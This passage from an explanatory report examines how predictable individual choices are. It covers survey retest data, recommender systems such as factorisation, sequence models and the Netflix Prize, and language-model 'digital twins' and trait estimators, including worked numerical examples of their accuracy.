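Across all the measures, the average correlation was 0.17, and between different kinds of measure it was about 0.1 or lower. Noise doesn't seem to be the main reason the correlations are low, because differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in them. A person's reported habits can be quite stable and still predict poorly which lottery they will choose.

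### The same questions, four weeks apart

Ahn and colleagues used a wider range of questions to estimate how much of people's answers is stable over time. Their data came from 2,057 people who had answered the same questions twice, a median of about four weeks apart. Of the 49 questions analyzed, ten asked whether people supported particular policies, ten asked them to guess how much of the public supported those policies, and 29 covered other subjects.

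The analysis divides each answer's deviation from the item mean into three parts. The person signal is how far someone's answers tend to be above or below average across all the questions. The person-by-item signal is the remaining deviation that recurs when the same person answers the same question again. The third part is noise.

In an invented example of the arithmetic, Ana and Ben each rate how much they like horror films and musicals from 0 to 100, then rate both again a month later.

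| | Horror films, first and second rating | Musicals, first and second rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 92, 68 | 18, 42 |
| Ben | 28, 52 | 62, 38 |
| Item mean | 60, 60 | 40, 40 |

Ana rates horror films 32 points above the item mean the first time and 8 above it the second, an average of +20. She rates musicals 22 points below the mean and then 2 above it, an average of −10. Her person signal is the mean of these two averages, +5. Subtracting it from each average leaves her person-by-item signal, +15 for horror films and −15 for musicals. The noise is the 12 points by which each rating falls above or below her average for that item. Ben's figures are the same with the signs reversed.

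The variance of each part is the average of its squared values, which gives 25 for the person signal (6% of the total), 225 for the person-by-item signal (57%) and 144 for noise (37%). In real data the noise does not cancel exactly over two occasions, so Ahn and colleagues estimated the shares with a statistical model fitted to everyone's answers at once. Their estimates were close to the shares in the example.

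| Part of the deviation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% |
| Person signal | 6.4% |
| Noise | 38.8% |

A system with perfect data on each person's general tendency, and nothing else about them, could explain only 6.4% of the variance in deviations (a correlation of 0.25). If it also had each person's stable answer to each question, it could explain 61.2% (a correlation of 0.78). Even a person's single earlier answer to the same question, despite its noise, recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal. Language models given a profile of the person but not that answer recovered only about a tenth of the signal.

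These figures give some support to both sides of the person-situation debate. People's answers were fairly stable over a month, so the differences between people were not just products of the moment. But knowing whether someone generally answered high or low did little to help predict a particular answer. Firm political opinions alone don't explain this, because the person-by-item signal accounted for 49.7% of the variance on the 29 questions on other subjects, compared with 55.7% on the ten questions about people's own support for policies.

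Part of the person-by-item signal, though, comes from broader traits that affect many answers. Suppose a committed conservative strongly supports some policies and strongly opposes others. These answers largely cancel out in that person's average, so most of the effect of their ideology counts as person-by-item signal. A profile that recorded the ideology could predict some of those answers. Ahn and colleagues also fitted a standard regression that used people's earlier survey records to predict their answers, training it on other participants' answers to the same questions. It explained about 15% of the variance in deviations, more than twice what the person signal alone could explain.

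The balance also depends on which questions researchers ask. The studies of students' traits measured one trait at a time and found that general differences between people were about as large as their individual reactions to situations. In another dataset that Ahn and colleagues examined, people's average deviations accounted for 13.4% of the variance instead of 6.4%. Most of what is stable in a person can be specific to particular questions, but the ratio varies.

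### When the situation itself changes

A retest keeps the situation much the same because people answer the same questions. The analysis also removed the item means, and with them any effect that a question's wording had on everyone. The 61.2% therefore does not measure how much people's answers would change if someone changed the wording, the options or the setting.

People's differences from one another can be very stable even when a change of question moves nearly everyone. In the experiment with bets, the share of students who favoured the safer bet fell from 51% to 12% when they switched from choosing to pricing. An analysis like that of Ahn and colleagues would treat the choice and the price comparison as separate items and subtract each item's mean, which would remove this drop of 39 percentage points.

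A retest also can't show why an answer is stable. Most people keep the same job, income and household over four weeks, which could keep their answers the same too. Stigler and Becker would look to circumstances like these before assuming a difference in taste.

To find out how much a situation changes one person's choices, researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly in each of several versions of it. They could then separate a person's lasting reaction to one version from noise, as Mischel and Shoda did using repeated observations of children in the same situations.

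### Do people know what they want before they shop?

The marketing professors David Gal and Itamar Simonson use the idea of constructed preferences to argue that companies cannot predict consumers nearly as well as many people fear. In Fortune, Gal wrote that people have general preferences, such as for quality, ease of use or a favourite colour, but few start shopping for a toaster with a particular model in mind or knowing how much extra they would pay for a more attractive one. They work this out while deciding, and the result depends on many things that nobody can foresee.

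Gal adds that shoppers now find much of the important information at the last moment. A shopper may read a review that praises a feature they had never thought about and buy a different toaster as a result. He accepts that some choices are easy to predict. Someone who buys a latte every morning will probably buy one tomorrow, and Xbox owners are more likely than PlayStation owners to respond to ads for Xbox games.

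The retest figures count against the strongest version of this argument, in which preferences for specific things "do not exist to be predicted". If people made up each answer from whatever was on their minds, their deviations would not recur a month later, yet more than half of the variance did. People may well construct their answers each time, but they seem to base them on many of the same considerations. A shopper who had never thought about toasters might still choose the same model on two different days if the shop, prices and reviews were the same.

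Nearly two fifths of the variance in the survey was noise even though the questions had not changed, a result more favourable to Gal and Simonson. In a real shop the choice itself would often change, as new reviews, prices and rival products added variation that the survey did not measure. The survey also asked for opinions on public policy, which people may have formed long before, so preferences between unfamiliar products could well be less stable.

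The large person-by-item signal also makes a first purchase hard to predict, whether or not the person already has a preference. The best predictor of a person's answer was their earlier answer to the same question. A coffee shop may have hundreds of past orders from a regular customer, but a retailer has no comparable record for someone who last bought a toaster ten years ago. It must rely on what that person bought in other categories or on what other customers chose.

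## How well do recommender systems predict what a person will pick next?

A recommender system with no record of someone buying toasters can still make predictions about toasters by combining that person's other choices with the choices of many other people. Much of this relies on factorisation, which predicts how much a person would like an item, and sequence models, which predict which item the person will choose next.

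### Factorisation

Picture a table with a row for each person, a column for each film and a rating in each cell. Nearly all the cells are empty, because nobody has seen most films. The Netflix Prize data contain about 100 million ratings by 480,000 people of 18,000 films, as Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues report in *Yambda-5B* (2025), so only about 1% of the cells have a rating. Factorisation estimates the missing ratings with a formula:

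predicted rating = overall mean + person's offset + film's offset + (person's vector × film's vector)

The person's offset is how far above or below the mean they tend to rate films, and the film's offset is how far above or below the mean people tend to rate it. Each vector is a short list of numbers. To multiply two vectors, the system multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results.

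In an invented example, the overall mean rating is 3.6 stars. Ana has an offset of −0.2 and the vector (1.0, −0.5). A thriller has an offset of +0.4 and the vector (0.6, −0.4). The dot product of the two vectors is 1.0 × 0.6 + (−0.5) × (−0.4) = 0.8, so Ana's predicted rating for the thriller is 3.6 − 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 4.6 stars.

| | Thriller | Musical |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, offsets only | 3.8 | 3.4 |
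| Ana, full formula | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Ben, offsets only | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Ben, full formula | 3.5 | 4.4 |

With offsets alone, both of them and every other user would get the same ranking, with the thriller first. Only the vectors can capture the person-by-item signal.

A computer learns the vectors by starting with random numbers, predicting the ratings people have already given, and repeatedly adjusting the numbers to shrink the squared errors. A penalty on large values limits overfitting. People who rated the same films similarly end up with similar vectors. A position in the vectors may match something recognisable, such as a taste for violence, but it doesn't have to. If someone has rated only two films, the computer has little data to fit, so its predictions for them stay close to the offsets.

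### The Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to the first team to cut the error of its own system, Cinematch, by 10%. The team that won in 2009 combined hundreds of models, many of them forms of factorisation. It reduced the root-mean-square error on the test ratings from 0.9525 stars to 0.8567, a drop of just under a tenth of a star on a scale from one to five.

The gain looks larger against a baseline that predicts each film's average rating for everyone, which had an error of about 1.05. Cinematch explained about 18% of the variance around the film averages, and the winning entry explained about 34%. Part of the explained variance came from adjusting for harsh and generous raters, which doesn't help predict which film a person would prefer. Noise in people's ratings limited how much further the error could fall.

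The contest asked teams to predict how people had rated films they had already chosen to rate, not which of 18,000 films a person would choose next.

### Sequence models

Sequence models address that second problem. Many are transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, with songs or films in place of words. A typical model works as follows:

1. It stores a vector for every item in the catalogue.
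2. It takes in a person's recent items in order, such as four episodes of a series and then a documentary.
3. It gives each of these items a weight and merges them into a single vector. The latest episode may count for more than the first.
4. It compares the merged vector with the vector of every item in the catalogue, which gives each item a score.
5. It turns the scores into probabilities.

For the last step, turning scores into probabilities, *Enhancing Sequential Music Recommendation with Personalized Popularity Awareness* (Abbattista, Anelli and colleagues, 2024) gives a standard formula called softmax. An item's probability is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of e raised to the power of each item's score. For a catalogue of three items with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%.

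During training, the model predicts each item in a large set of histories from the items before it, and the training algorithm adjusts the vectors and weights to make the correct item more probable. Some models score each item separately, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%. This matters little if a service only needs to rank the items.

Newer systems often give each item a short code and generate the next item's code piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. Learning directly from sequences has also become practical on a large scale. *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes how the streaming service Yandex Music replaced a ranking model that used hundreds of hand-made features with a single transformer that used none.

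### How often is the choice in the top ten?

Researchers usually score these systems by their hit rate. *Scalable Sequential Recommendation under Latency and Memory Constraints* (2026) defines the hit rate at K as the share of test cases in which the item a person chose is among the model's K highest-ranked items, so K = 10 allows ten guesses.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Graph Heuristic Reveals Shortcut-Solvable Benchmarks for Sequential Recommendation* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares current models with a rule that needs no training. The rule looks up what other people went on to choose after the last two items in a person's history, then ranks the candidates mainly by how similar their descriptions are to those of the two items. The table shows how often the item a person chose next was in the top ten when the researchers trained the models on earlier data and tested them on later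 choices.

| Data | Best trained model | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, CDs | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| Amazon, sports products | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| Amazon, beauty products | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Delicious, web bookmarks | 8.8% | 10.5% |
| MovieLens, films | 14.4% | 10.6% |
| Goodreads, comics | 22.9% | 26.1% |

Ten beauty products picked at random from about 12,000 would include the right one 0.08% of the time. The simple rule does about 40 times better but still misses 29 times out of 30.

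Most papers use an easier test, in which a model is trained on everything except each person's last item and then has to predict that item. Ploshkin and colleagues point out that this can let the model learn from events that happened after the choice it has to predict. On this test, the best trained models reached 3.8% to 7.2% on the same three Amazon datasets. Learning from later events may not explain the whole difference, because the stricter test also covers every later choice instead of one per person.

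The simple rule's success suggests that much of what is predictable in these data comes from a person's last item or two and from what other people chose next after the same items. The rule gives identical suggestions to two customers who have just bought the same two products. When Han and colleagues limited a standard transformer to the last item, its hit rate for beauty products fell only from 6.2% to 6.0%. Longer histories helped much more with MovieLens films and news articles. The trained models and the rule also tended to be right about different cases, so combining them might work better than using either alone.

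These datasets record choices imperfectly. The Amazon data come from product reviews, and MovieLens records when people rated films, which they may have watched in a different order.

A list of popular items is a weaker baseline. Ploshkin and colleagues tested several methods on a million users of Yandex Music. The ten most popular tracks covered 0.6% of the tracks a person listened to the next day, while ten tracks from a transformer covered 2.9%. Ten suggestions can't cover a full day of listening, so these figures are not comparable with the hit rates above. On a sample of 10,000 users, a much older method that suggests tracks similar to those a person has already played covered 3.7%, slightly more than the transformer's 3.3%.

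### Habits and new choices

A recommender that repeats a person's past choices can be harder to beat than one that suggests popular items. Abbattista and colleagues tested one that lists each person's own most-played tracks. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are higher when the right tracks are nearer the top of a list of ten.

| Method | Last.fm | Yandex Music |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular tracks overall | 0.089 | 0.042 |
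| Best ordinary transformer | 0.322 | 0.136 |
| Best transformer with the person's play counts added | 0.481 | 0.175 |
| The person's own most-played tracks | 0.506 | 0.183 |

The transformers took in at most 150 past plays, which may have limited their accuracy, since the average Last.fm history in the experiment had more than 5,000. Even so, the large improvement from adding play counts shows that much of the task is predicting replays.

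Tran, Sguerra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the past*, found the same pattern at Deezer, another music service. They used only tracks that people had selected themselves, and on average the person had already played 84% of the tracks in their next session. The best model scored only 3.3% on a similar ranking measure restricted to new tracks. Since a ten-track session contained fewer than two new tracks on average, a system designed for overall accuracy gains little by suggesting many of them.

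A service can choose how to balance accuracy and novelty. Mallamaci, Anelli and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Accuracy and Novelty with Sub-Item Popularity*, gradually increased the weight of a person's past plays in the ranking. Accuracy rose, but the recommended tracks became much more familiar to the listener.

How often people buy the same item again depends on the product. According to *Time-Interval-Aware Disentangled Expert Modeling for Next-Basket Recommendation* (2026), more than 40% of the grocery items in one dataset were bought again by the same person, while over 90% of home and sports items were not. An average hit rate can therefore combine very good predictions of weekly milk with very poor predictions of a first tent. Predictability also varies between people. Xu, Ding and Li (2026) found in *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* that people who prefer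 less popular items are harder to predict.

### People choose from what they see

Logged data also makes a predictor look more accurate than it is, because people can choose only from what is available to them, and the service decides much of that. In the data that Ploshkin and colleagues released, 49% of the 4.6 billion listens and 42% of the likes came from the service's own recommendations.

Suppose a streaming service has 10,000 titles, shows each person 20 of them on the home page, and gets 80% of its plays from that page. Ten titles chosen at random from the catalogue would include the person's choice 0.1% of the time. Ten chosen at random from the 20 on the home page would include it 40% of the time, so a predictor that could work out which titles were on the page would reach that hit rate without any information about which of them the person preferred. A model trained on old logs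 can gain some of this advantage by learning what the previous system tended to show people with similar histories.

This problem, known as exposure bias, can also make a good system look worse. If Ana would have loved a film that the old system never showed her, the log has no record of her watching it, so the test will mark a new system wrong for ranking it first. Tests on logs therefore favour systems that resemble the one that produced the logs.

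Restricting a test to choices that people made for themselves, as Tran and colleagues did, reduces the bias but may not remove it. For example, a listener may search for a song because the service played it to her last month.

### The entropy limit

Some researchers have tried to estimate the highest accuracy any predictor could reach, without building one. They start from entropy, a measure of how uncertain the next choice is, given the choices before it. Entropy is 0 if someone always makes the same choice and 2 bits if they pick among four equally likely options.

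A result called Fano's inequality turns entropy into a limit on accuracy. If S is the entropy in bits and N is the number of options, the highest possible accuracy, Π, is the solution of:

S = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂ (1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂ (N − 1)

The formula describes a person who picks one favourite option with probability Π and chooses equally often among the other N − 1. Any other pattern with the same entropy gives the favourite a lower probability.

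With 100 options and 2 bits of entropy, the limit is about 81%. At that value, the first two terms add up to 0.71 bits and the last contributes 1.29. With 10,000 options and the same 2 bits, the limit rises to about 89%, because picks other than the favourite are harder to guess and fewer of them produce the same total uncertainty.

The best-known result of this kind comes from Song and colleagues, who in 2010 used phone records to follow about 45,000 people from one phone mast to another. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) describes how Song's team estimated entropy from the length of the stretches that recur in each person's record. Someone who alternates between home and work has long repeated stretches and so low entropy. For a typical person, the limit on predictability was 93%.

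That figure is an upper limit that no one had reached, but later work came close to it in a different setting. Lu and colleagues used phone data from 500,000 people in Côte d'Ivoire. Predictions based on how often each person visited each place were right about 80% of the time, and adding the person's current location raised this above 90%. High accuracy is easier to reach when predicting location because people stay in the same place for hours. The limit is lower when researchers record locations less often and for people who often visit new places.

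The limit also falls when researchers count only the places a person could reach in the next step. Smith and colleagues found that this correction lowered the estimate at every resolution they tried, by more than 30% in the most extreme case.

The choice of N matters even more for recommender systems. If a listener is equally likely to play any of four songs next, the entropy is 2 bits and no one can guess the song correctly more than 25% of the time. But if all 9.4 million tracks in the Yandex data count as options, the formula gives a limit of 93%. That limit is mathematically correct but far too loose to show how predictable the listener is.

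Simulations confirm that the standard method can overestimate the limit of prediction accuracy. In *Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) generated artificial choices for which the best possible accuracy was 20%. The standard method estimated a limit of about 72%, which was 261% too high. When Xu, Ding and Li enlarged an artificial catalogue but kept the best possible accuracy fixed, the estimated limit still rose.

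The 2023 paper tries to correct the method with a tighter limit that accounts for how much more often people choose popular items than others, but this limit is too low for two of its four shopping datasets. For those two, the limit on a single guess was about 18%, while existing algorithms had already reached 22% on the same task.

Xu, Ding and Li calculate a floor for the best possible accuracy, which doesn't depend on the number of options. If the entropy is S bits, the best predictor must be right at least 2 to the power of −S of the time, which is 25% for 2 bits. With 100 options, the ceiling is 81%, so the best possible accuracy lies somewhere in the wide range between 25% and 81%. Their estimate ranked 11 datasets by difficulty in nearly the same order as the hit rates of the best models did, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.86 for the standard Fano estimate. Such estimates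 can therefore help identify which datasets are harder, but they are much less reliable for measuring how far a system is from the best possible accuracy.

Like the retest benchmarks for gambles, these limits apply only to predictors that use the same information, in this case the sequence of past choices.

### Why a useful ranking can be a poor guess

A recommender rarely has to predict the exact item a person will choose, because a service like Netflix can fill a screen with titles and viewers can quickly skip the wrong ones. Xu, Ding and Li (2023) report that the best model for one MovieLens dataset ranked the right film first 6.8% of the time and in the top twenty 39% of the time. For groceries from the delivery service Instacart, they report 3.8% for a single guess and 17.5% for ten.

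Suppose Ana has a 1% chance of choosing each of the ten most popular titles, and a 3% chance of choosing each of ten titles that a recommender system picks for her. Replacing the popular list with the personalised one raises the chance that her choice is on the list from 10% to 30%. But if the system had to predict a single title, it would still be wrong 97% of the time.

The tests also count every item except the chosen one as a mistake, even if the person would have been just as happy with several others. If Ana would enjoy any of thirty films, a list with five of them would be useful to her even if it left out the one she would have chosen on her own.

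Netflix adopted some methods from the early stages of its contest but never used the full winning entry, because it judged that the small gain in accuracy did not justify the engineering work. Services can also judge a recommender by what people do after it changes, rather than by its accuracy. *Sona Technical Report* used the number of active users as its main measure, and the new system raised that number 2.35 times as much as the strongest earlier model did.

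## How well can language models predict what a particular person will say or choose?

A recommender system needs a record of a person's choices from the catalogue it ranks. A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can work from almost any text, such as essays, social media posts, an interview or a list of survey answers. It can also predict the person's answers to questions they have never been asked. Researchers use language models to estimate people's traits and to answer questions as a particular person would.

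### Estimating traits from digital traces

This research began with simpler data, the pages people liked on Facebook. In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel used these Likes to estimate private attributes, including personality and political views. In 2015 Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell reported that estimates from Likes matched people's own answers to a personality questionnaire better than their friends' ratings did.

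*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents Chiron, a language model that estimates 109 characteristics, such as extraversion and anxiety, from a person's writing or questionnaire answers. On five collections of personal writing, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.39 with the writers' own questionnaire scores. General models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, reached 0.32 to 0.35. For depression among Romanian writers, however, one general model reached 0.44 and Chiron 0.36.

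A correlation of 0.39 means that the estimates explain 15% of the variance in the scores. Suppose a model uses Ana's posts to estimate her extraversion at one standard deviation above average, higher than about 84% of people. If scores follow a bell curve:

- the best guess for her questionnaire score is only 0.39 standard deviations above average, or about the 65th percentile
- there is a 66% chance that she scores above average at all
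- the range that has a 95% chance of containing her score runs from the 8th percentile to the 99th.

If the model guessed which of two random people was more extraverted, it would be right about 63% of the time, or 61% with a correlation of 0.35. Part of the error comes from the questionnaires, since people's answers to them vary too.

The same estimates are more useful for groups. If an advertiser selected the 10% of people with the highest estimates for a trait, their average score on that trait would be about 0.68 standard deviations above the mean. That could matter to someone tailoring messages to traits, even though many people in the group would not have the trait.

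Predicting a choice from an estimated trait is even harder than estimating the trait. Suppose extraversion correlates at 0.3 with accepting a particular invitation. If an estimate that correlates at 0.39 with extraversion is related to the choice only through that trait, it will correlate with the choice at 0.39 × 0.3, or about 0.12, and explain just over 1% of the variance.

Ye and colleagues also criticise general models for making people look too similar. On the personality scores of Reddit users, the general models' estimates had only 38% to 41% of the spread of the self-reports, while Chiron's had 57%. A wide spread is better for imitating a population, but not for guessing one person's score. When the evidence is weak, the best guesses stay close to the average, and their spread, as a share of the real spread, equals the correlation between the guesses and the real scores. Chiron's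 correlations for these users were between 0.25 and 0.34, so a spread of 57% was too wide for its estimates to be the best guesses.

### Making a model stand in for a person

Researchers often call a simulation of a particular person a digital twin. The usual way to build and test one is as follows:

1. They collect a record of the person, such as an interview transcript, survey answers or past choices.
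2. They put the record in the model's prompt and ask it to answer as that person.
3. They ask the model a question that the person has also answered but that is not in the record.
4. They compare the two answers.

The records vary a lot in length. In one set of tests that Ahn and colleagues analysed, a list of demographic facts was about 120 tokens long (a token is a piece of text about the length of a short word), and a full record of earlier survey answers was about 2,100.

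Researchers can also fine-tune the model by training it further on recorded human answers so that it gives those answers a higher probability. This can teach it how people in general respond, how one answer tends to go with another, or both.

The best-known digital twins come from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, which Joon Sung Park and colleagues released in 2024. They simulated about 1,000 people using material that included two-hour interviews. The simulations reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

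The 85% is the simulations' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers, not the share of answers the simulations got right. If people repeated 80% of their answers, a simulation with this score would match 68% of their answers. The ratio corrects for people's inconsistency, but it doesn't subtract what a predictor could get right without any information about the person.

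### Centaur and the problem of separate experiments

In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on Psych-101, a large collection of choices from psychology experiments. Each record describes a task in words and then lists one person's choices and their results in order. Centaur predicts each choice from what came before it.

In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) credit Centaur with predicting behaviour in a broad range of tasks, often better than models that psychologists designed for a single task. They criticise its training data, Psych-101, for not linking the same people across experiments. Centaur therefore could not learn, for example, whether people who take risks with money also explore more when they have to find the best of several options.

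Ye and colleagues raise a different concern, that such models can learn shortcuts that work in one task and fail in others. Centaur also did poorly when Ahn and colleagues tested it on survey questions. Given a summary of each person's psychological profile, it explained 0.20% of the variance in deviations, compared with 0.18% for the general model Llama. The test was hard for Centaur because it was trained on sequences of choices rather than descriptions of people.

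To fill the gap, Asano's team had 601 people complete tasks from two of four groups:

- learning which option pays best
- weighing risks and delays
- working out categories and quantities
- sharing or cooperating with others.

Each group had three tasks. The researchers retrained a small language model on Psych-101 to make their own version of Centaur, then trained it further to predict a person's choices in one task from that person's behaviour in another. They called the result Cross-Centaur and tested it on people who were not in its training data.

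The most informative test compared how well Cross-Centaur predicted a person's choices when it was given that person's choices in another task, a different person's choices in that other task, or neither. The table converts the published scores into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to each token of the choices people made.

| Task to predict | Same person's behaviour | Another person's behaviour | No other behaviour |
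|---|---|---|---|
| Learning what pays | 46.1% | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| Risks and delays | 45.4% | 42.4% | 41.1% |
| Categories and quantities | 45.8% | 45.6% | 44.8% |
| Sharing and cooperating | 34.5% | 32.7% | 32.5% |

A person's own behaviour in another task always helped more than someone else's, so something about individuals carries over from task to task. But the gain was at most three percentage points, partly because the model also received the person's earlier choices in the task it was predicting, which left less for the other task to add. The gain was largest for risks and delays. The measures of risk-taking that Bagaïni and colleagues compared had an average correlation of only 0.17, but even a weak general tendency can improve predictions slightly.

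When Asano and colleagues left a task out of this further training, Cross-Centaur did better than their version of Centaur on nine of the twelve tasks and worse on three, but the differences were all small. Cross-Centaur had mostly learned how behaviour in these particular tasks is related, and had learned much less that it could apply to new tasks.

### Predicting biased decisions from a conversation

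A conversation may also reveal information about a person. For *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) recruited 1,648 people to talk with a chatbot, which led up to a classic decision problem. Three of the six problems tested framing effects, in which the wording changes what people choose. The other three tested status quo bias, the tendency to favour an option because it is already in place.

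Some people first had a simple conversation, with yes-or-no questions about subjects such as music. Others had a harder one, in which they had to compare several performers' fees and ratings and remember the details. The harder conversation made two of the framing effects stronger.

The researchers then asked language models to predict each person's decision. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 was right when it received only the problem, the problem and the person's demographic details, or the problem, the demographic details and the conversation.

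| Decision | Problem only | With demographics | With the conversation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choice | 52% | 62% | 60% |
| Restaurant, distance in miles or minutes | 47% | 48% | 48% |
| Public transport or car | 34% | 47% | 63% |
| Budget allocation | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Investment | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| College job | 61% | 56% | 53% |

The conversation clearly helped with two of the six problems, but the first column makes those gains less impressive. If each problem had two options, reversing every answer would have raised accuracy on the investment problem from 28% to 72%. On the transport problem, it would have given 66%, slightly better than the model did with the conversation. Knowing to reverse the answers would require data on other people's decisions, but no information about the individual.

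Pilli and Nallur also replaced everything the participants had said with random text, and accuracy hardly changed. The model's predictions depended mainly on the structure of the conversation, so two people whose conversations had the same structure would get nearly the same prediction whatever they said. This structure is information about the situation rather than the person, but it can still be useful because a demanding conversation did change how people decided.

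The models also exaggerated some biases. Participants found a college job more attractive when it was the status quo, but making it the status quo changed nearly all of GPT-4.1's simulated decisions. When the researchers told the model to be highly susceptible to bias, it showed strong effects even on problems where people had shown none.

### When the average answer beats the digital twin

Ahn and colleagues compared digital twins from four datasets with the item mean, which is the average answer to each question. The item mean was more accurate in all four datasets, and the model explained only 1.8% to 10.8% of the variance in people's deviations from it. An accuracy of 100 means exact agreement, but the measures differ between rows.

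| Data | Model | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Variance in deviations explained by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 new studies of people from a survey panel | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| The panel's original survey | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| US election survey, 2016 | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| Social science experiments | Qwen, fine-tuned | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

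The twins contained some information about individuals. When the researchers matched each person in the new studies with another participant's predictions, the 4.4% fell to almost zero in all 10,000 reshuffles.

A model can have such information and still lose to the item mean for two reasons. First, it has to guess the item means, and in the new studies GPT-4.1's average answers were off by 8.6 points out of 100. Second, its predictions can differ too much from person to person. After removing the errors in the item means, the model's deviations correlated with the real ones at about 0.24, but they were typically 63% as spread out. If r is the correlation and s is the relative spread, the squared error compared with the item mean's is:

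1 − 2rs + s²

With r = 0.24 and s = 0.63, this comes to about 1.09, so the squared error would be 9% larger than the item mean's even if the model predicted every item mean correctly. Shrinking the spread from 63% to 24% would make the error 6% smaller than the item mean's. A model with weak information about people should therefore keep its predictions close to the average, and this model's predictions were too far from it.

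More information about a person improved predictions only slightly. GPT-4.1 explained 0.1% of the variance in deviations with no information about the person, 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with the full record. Newer models did no better with the full record. GPT-5 explained 2.2% and Gemini 3 Pro 2.8%.

In the panel's original survey, the model recovered about a third of the person signal (a general tendency to answer high or low) but only about a tenth of the much larger person-by-item signal.

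The subject of the question mattered far more than the length of the record. For ten questions about which policies people supported, the recovered person-by-item signal amounted to 13.4% of the variance in deviations. For the 29 questions not about policy, it was 0.4%, although people's answers to them contained almost as much stable signal. The subject also mattered in the election survey, where GPT-3 explained 21% of the variance for political ideology and 19% for party, but only 0.05% for patriotism. Many political attitudes are correlated with one another and with demographic facts. Someone's age, education and personality are less informative about how they will respond to an unfamiliar product.

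Fine-tuning made two of the models worse at telling people apart. The person-by-item signal they recovered fell from 4.3% of the variance to 1.7% in the new studies, and from 5.7% to 0.5% in the original survey. In the new studies, the spread of their answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread. The simulated population looked more realistic because its answers varied more, but much of the added variation did not match how the real people differed.

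A third model was fine-tuned on data from 170 social science experiments, but what it learned did not carry over to new ones. One version explained 7.6% of the variance in deviations in the training experiments but only 0.7% in 40 others. An ordinary model without this fine-tuning explained 1.8% in the same 40.

### How a score of 85% can hide weak predictions

Suppose 70% of people give the more common answer to each survey question, and people repeat 80% of their own answers two weeks later. A program that always predicts the more common answer would score 70/80, or 88%, on Park's measure, which is higher than a score of 85% even though the program makes the same predictions for everyone.

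Ahn and colleagues found much the same thing in the panel's original survey. People reproduced their own answers with an accuracy of 81.6. The digital twins reached 72.7, or 89% of that, while predicting the item mean reached 93% of it. On deviations from the item mean, the twins explained 5.3% of the variance out of a possible 61.2%, or about 9% of that maximum.

The 89% and the 9% therefore describe the same model and largely the same people, but only the 89% includes credit for getting the average answer right. That figure may be useful to a researcher who wants to know roughly what a population thinks, but an employer or advertiser who wants to know what Ana thinks needs the 9% figure.

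Park's team did not report an item-mean baseline, so their 85% figure doesn't measure how much the simulations captured about each person. Two-hour interviews may contain more useful information than survey records. To find out, researchers would have to score the interview-based simulations on deviations from the item means too.

### What explains Chiron's lead?

Chiron's results seem to contradict the finding that fine-tuning does little to improve predictions about individuals. Ye and colleagues gave Chiron part of each person's record and asked it to predict the rest, across 29 sets of questionnaires, posts and other data. On average it got 50.4% of the answers right, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for three leading general models, and it came first in 28 of the 29 sets.

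However, the paper compares Chiron only with other language models, not with the item mean or the most common answer to each question. For 25 of the 29 sets, Chiron's training included other people's answers to the same questions, and the general models had no such training. Chiron could have learned which answers are common, in which case some of its lead would come from better knowledge of people in general.

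There are signs that this happened. Chiron got 39.1% of answers right on four questionnaires that the researchers had left out of its training for this task, while the best general model got 37.0%. Chiron's lead over that model fell from almost ten percentage points to about two. Even this test was not completely new to Chiron, because three of the four questionnaires appear in the data for its trait estimates.

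Chiron also learned how people use rating scales. In one demonstration, the researchers gave an invented person four increasing levels of orderliness and asked how much that person would enjoy maintaining employee records, on a scale from 1 to 5. Chiron's average prediction rose from 2.3 to 2.9, 3.6 and 4.4. The model the team built Chiron from stayed between 1.1 and 1.3 for the first three levels, then jumped to 5.0. People often choose the middle of a scale, so a model that avoids it will lose accuracy for reasons that have little to do with the particular person whose answers it is predicting.

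Three datasets also account for more than a third of Chiron's average lead over GPT-6 Sol. Two involve labeling people's posts for low self-esteem or mental-health conditions, and the third uses questions that a language model wrote about bloggers. Without these three, Chiron averages 47.6% and GPT-6 Sol 41.6%. The remaining lead is still substantial, but it comes mostly from predicting questionnaire answers from other answers to the same questionnaire, where many items cover similar things.

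Chiron may still have learned something about individuals. Training on thousands of completed questionnaires could teach it which answers tend to occur together, which would help it predict a person's answer to one question from their answers to others. To help test whether it did this, the researchers could score the most common answer to each question on the same test, and they could shuffle Chiron's predictions among the people who answered each question.

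### Is the missing information in the record?

A digital twin may miss a person's stable answer because the record lacks the relevant information or because the model fails to use it. The regression that Ahn and colleagues fitted to the same records helps distinguish these two causes. For each question, it computes a weighted sum of all the entries in the record, with a penalty that keeps the weights small.

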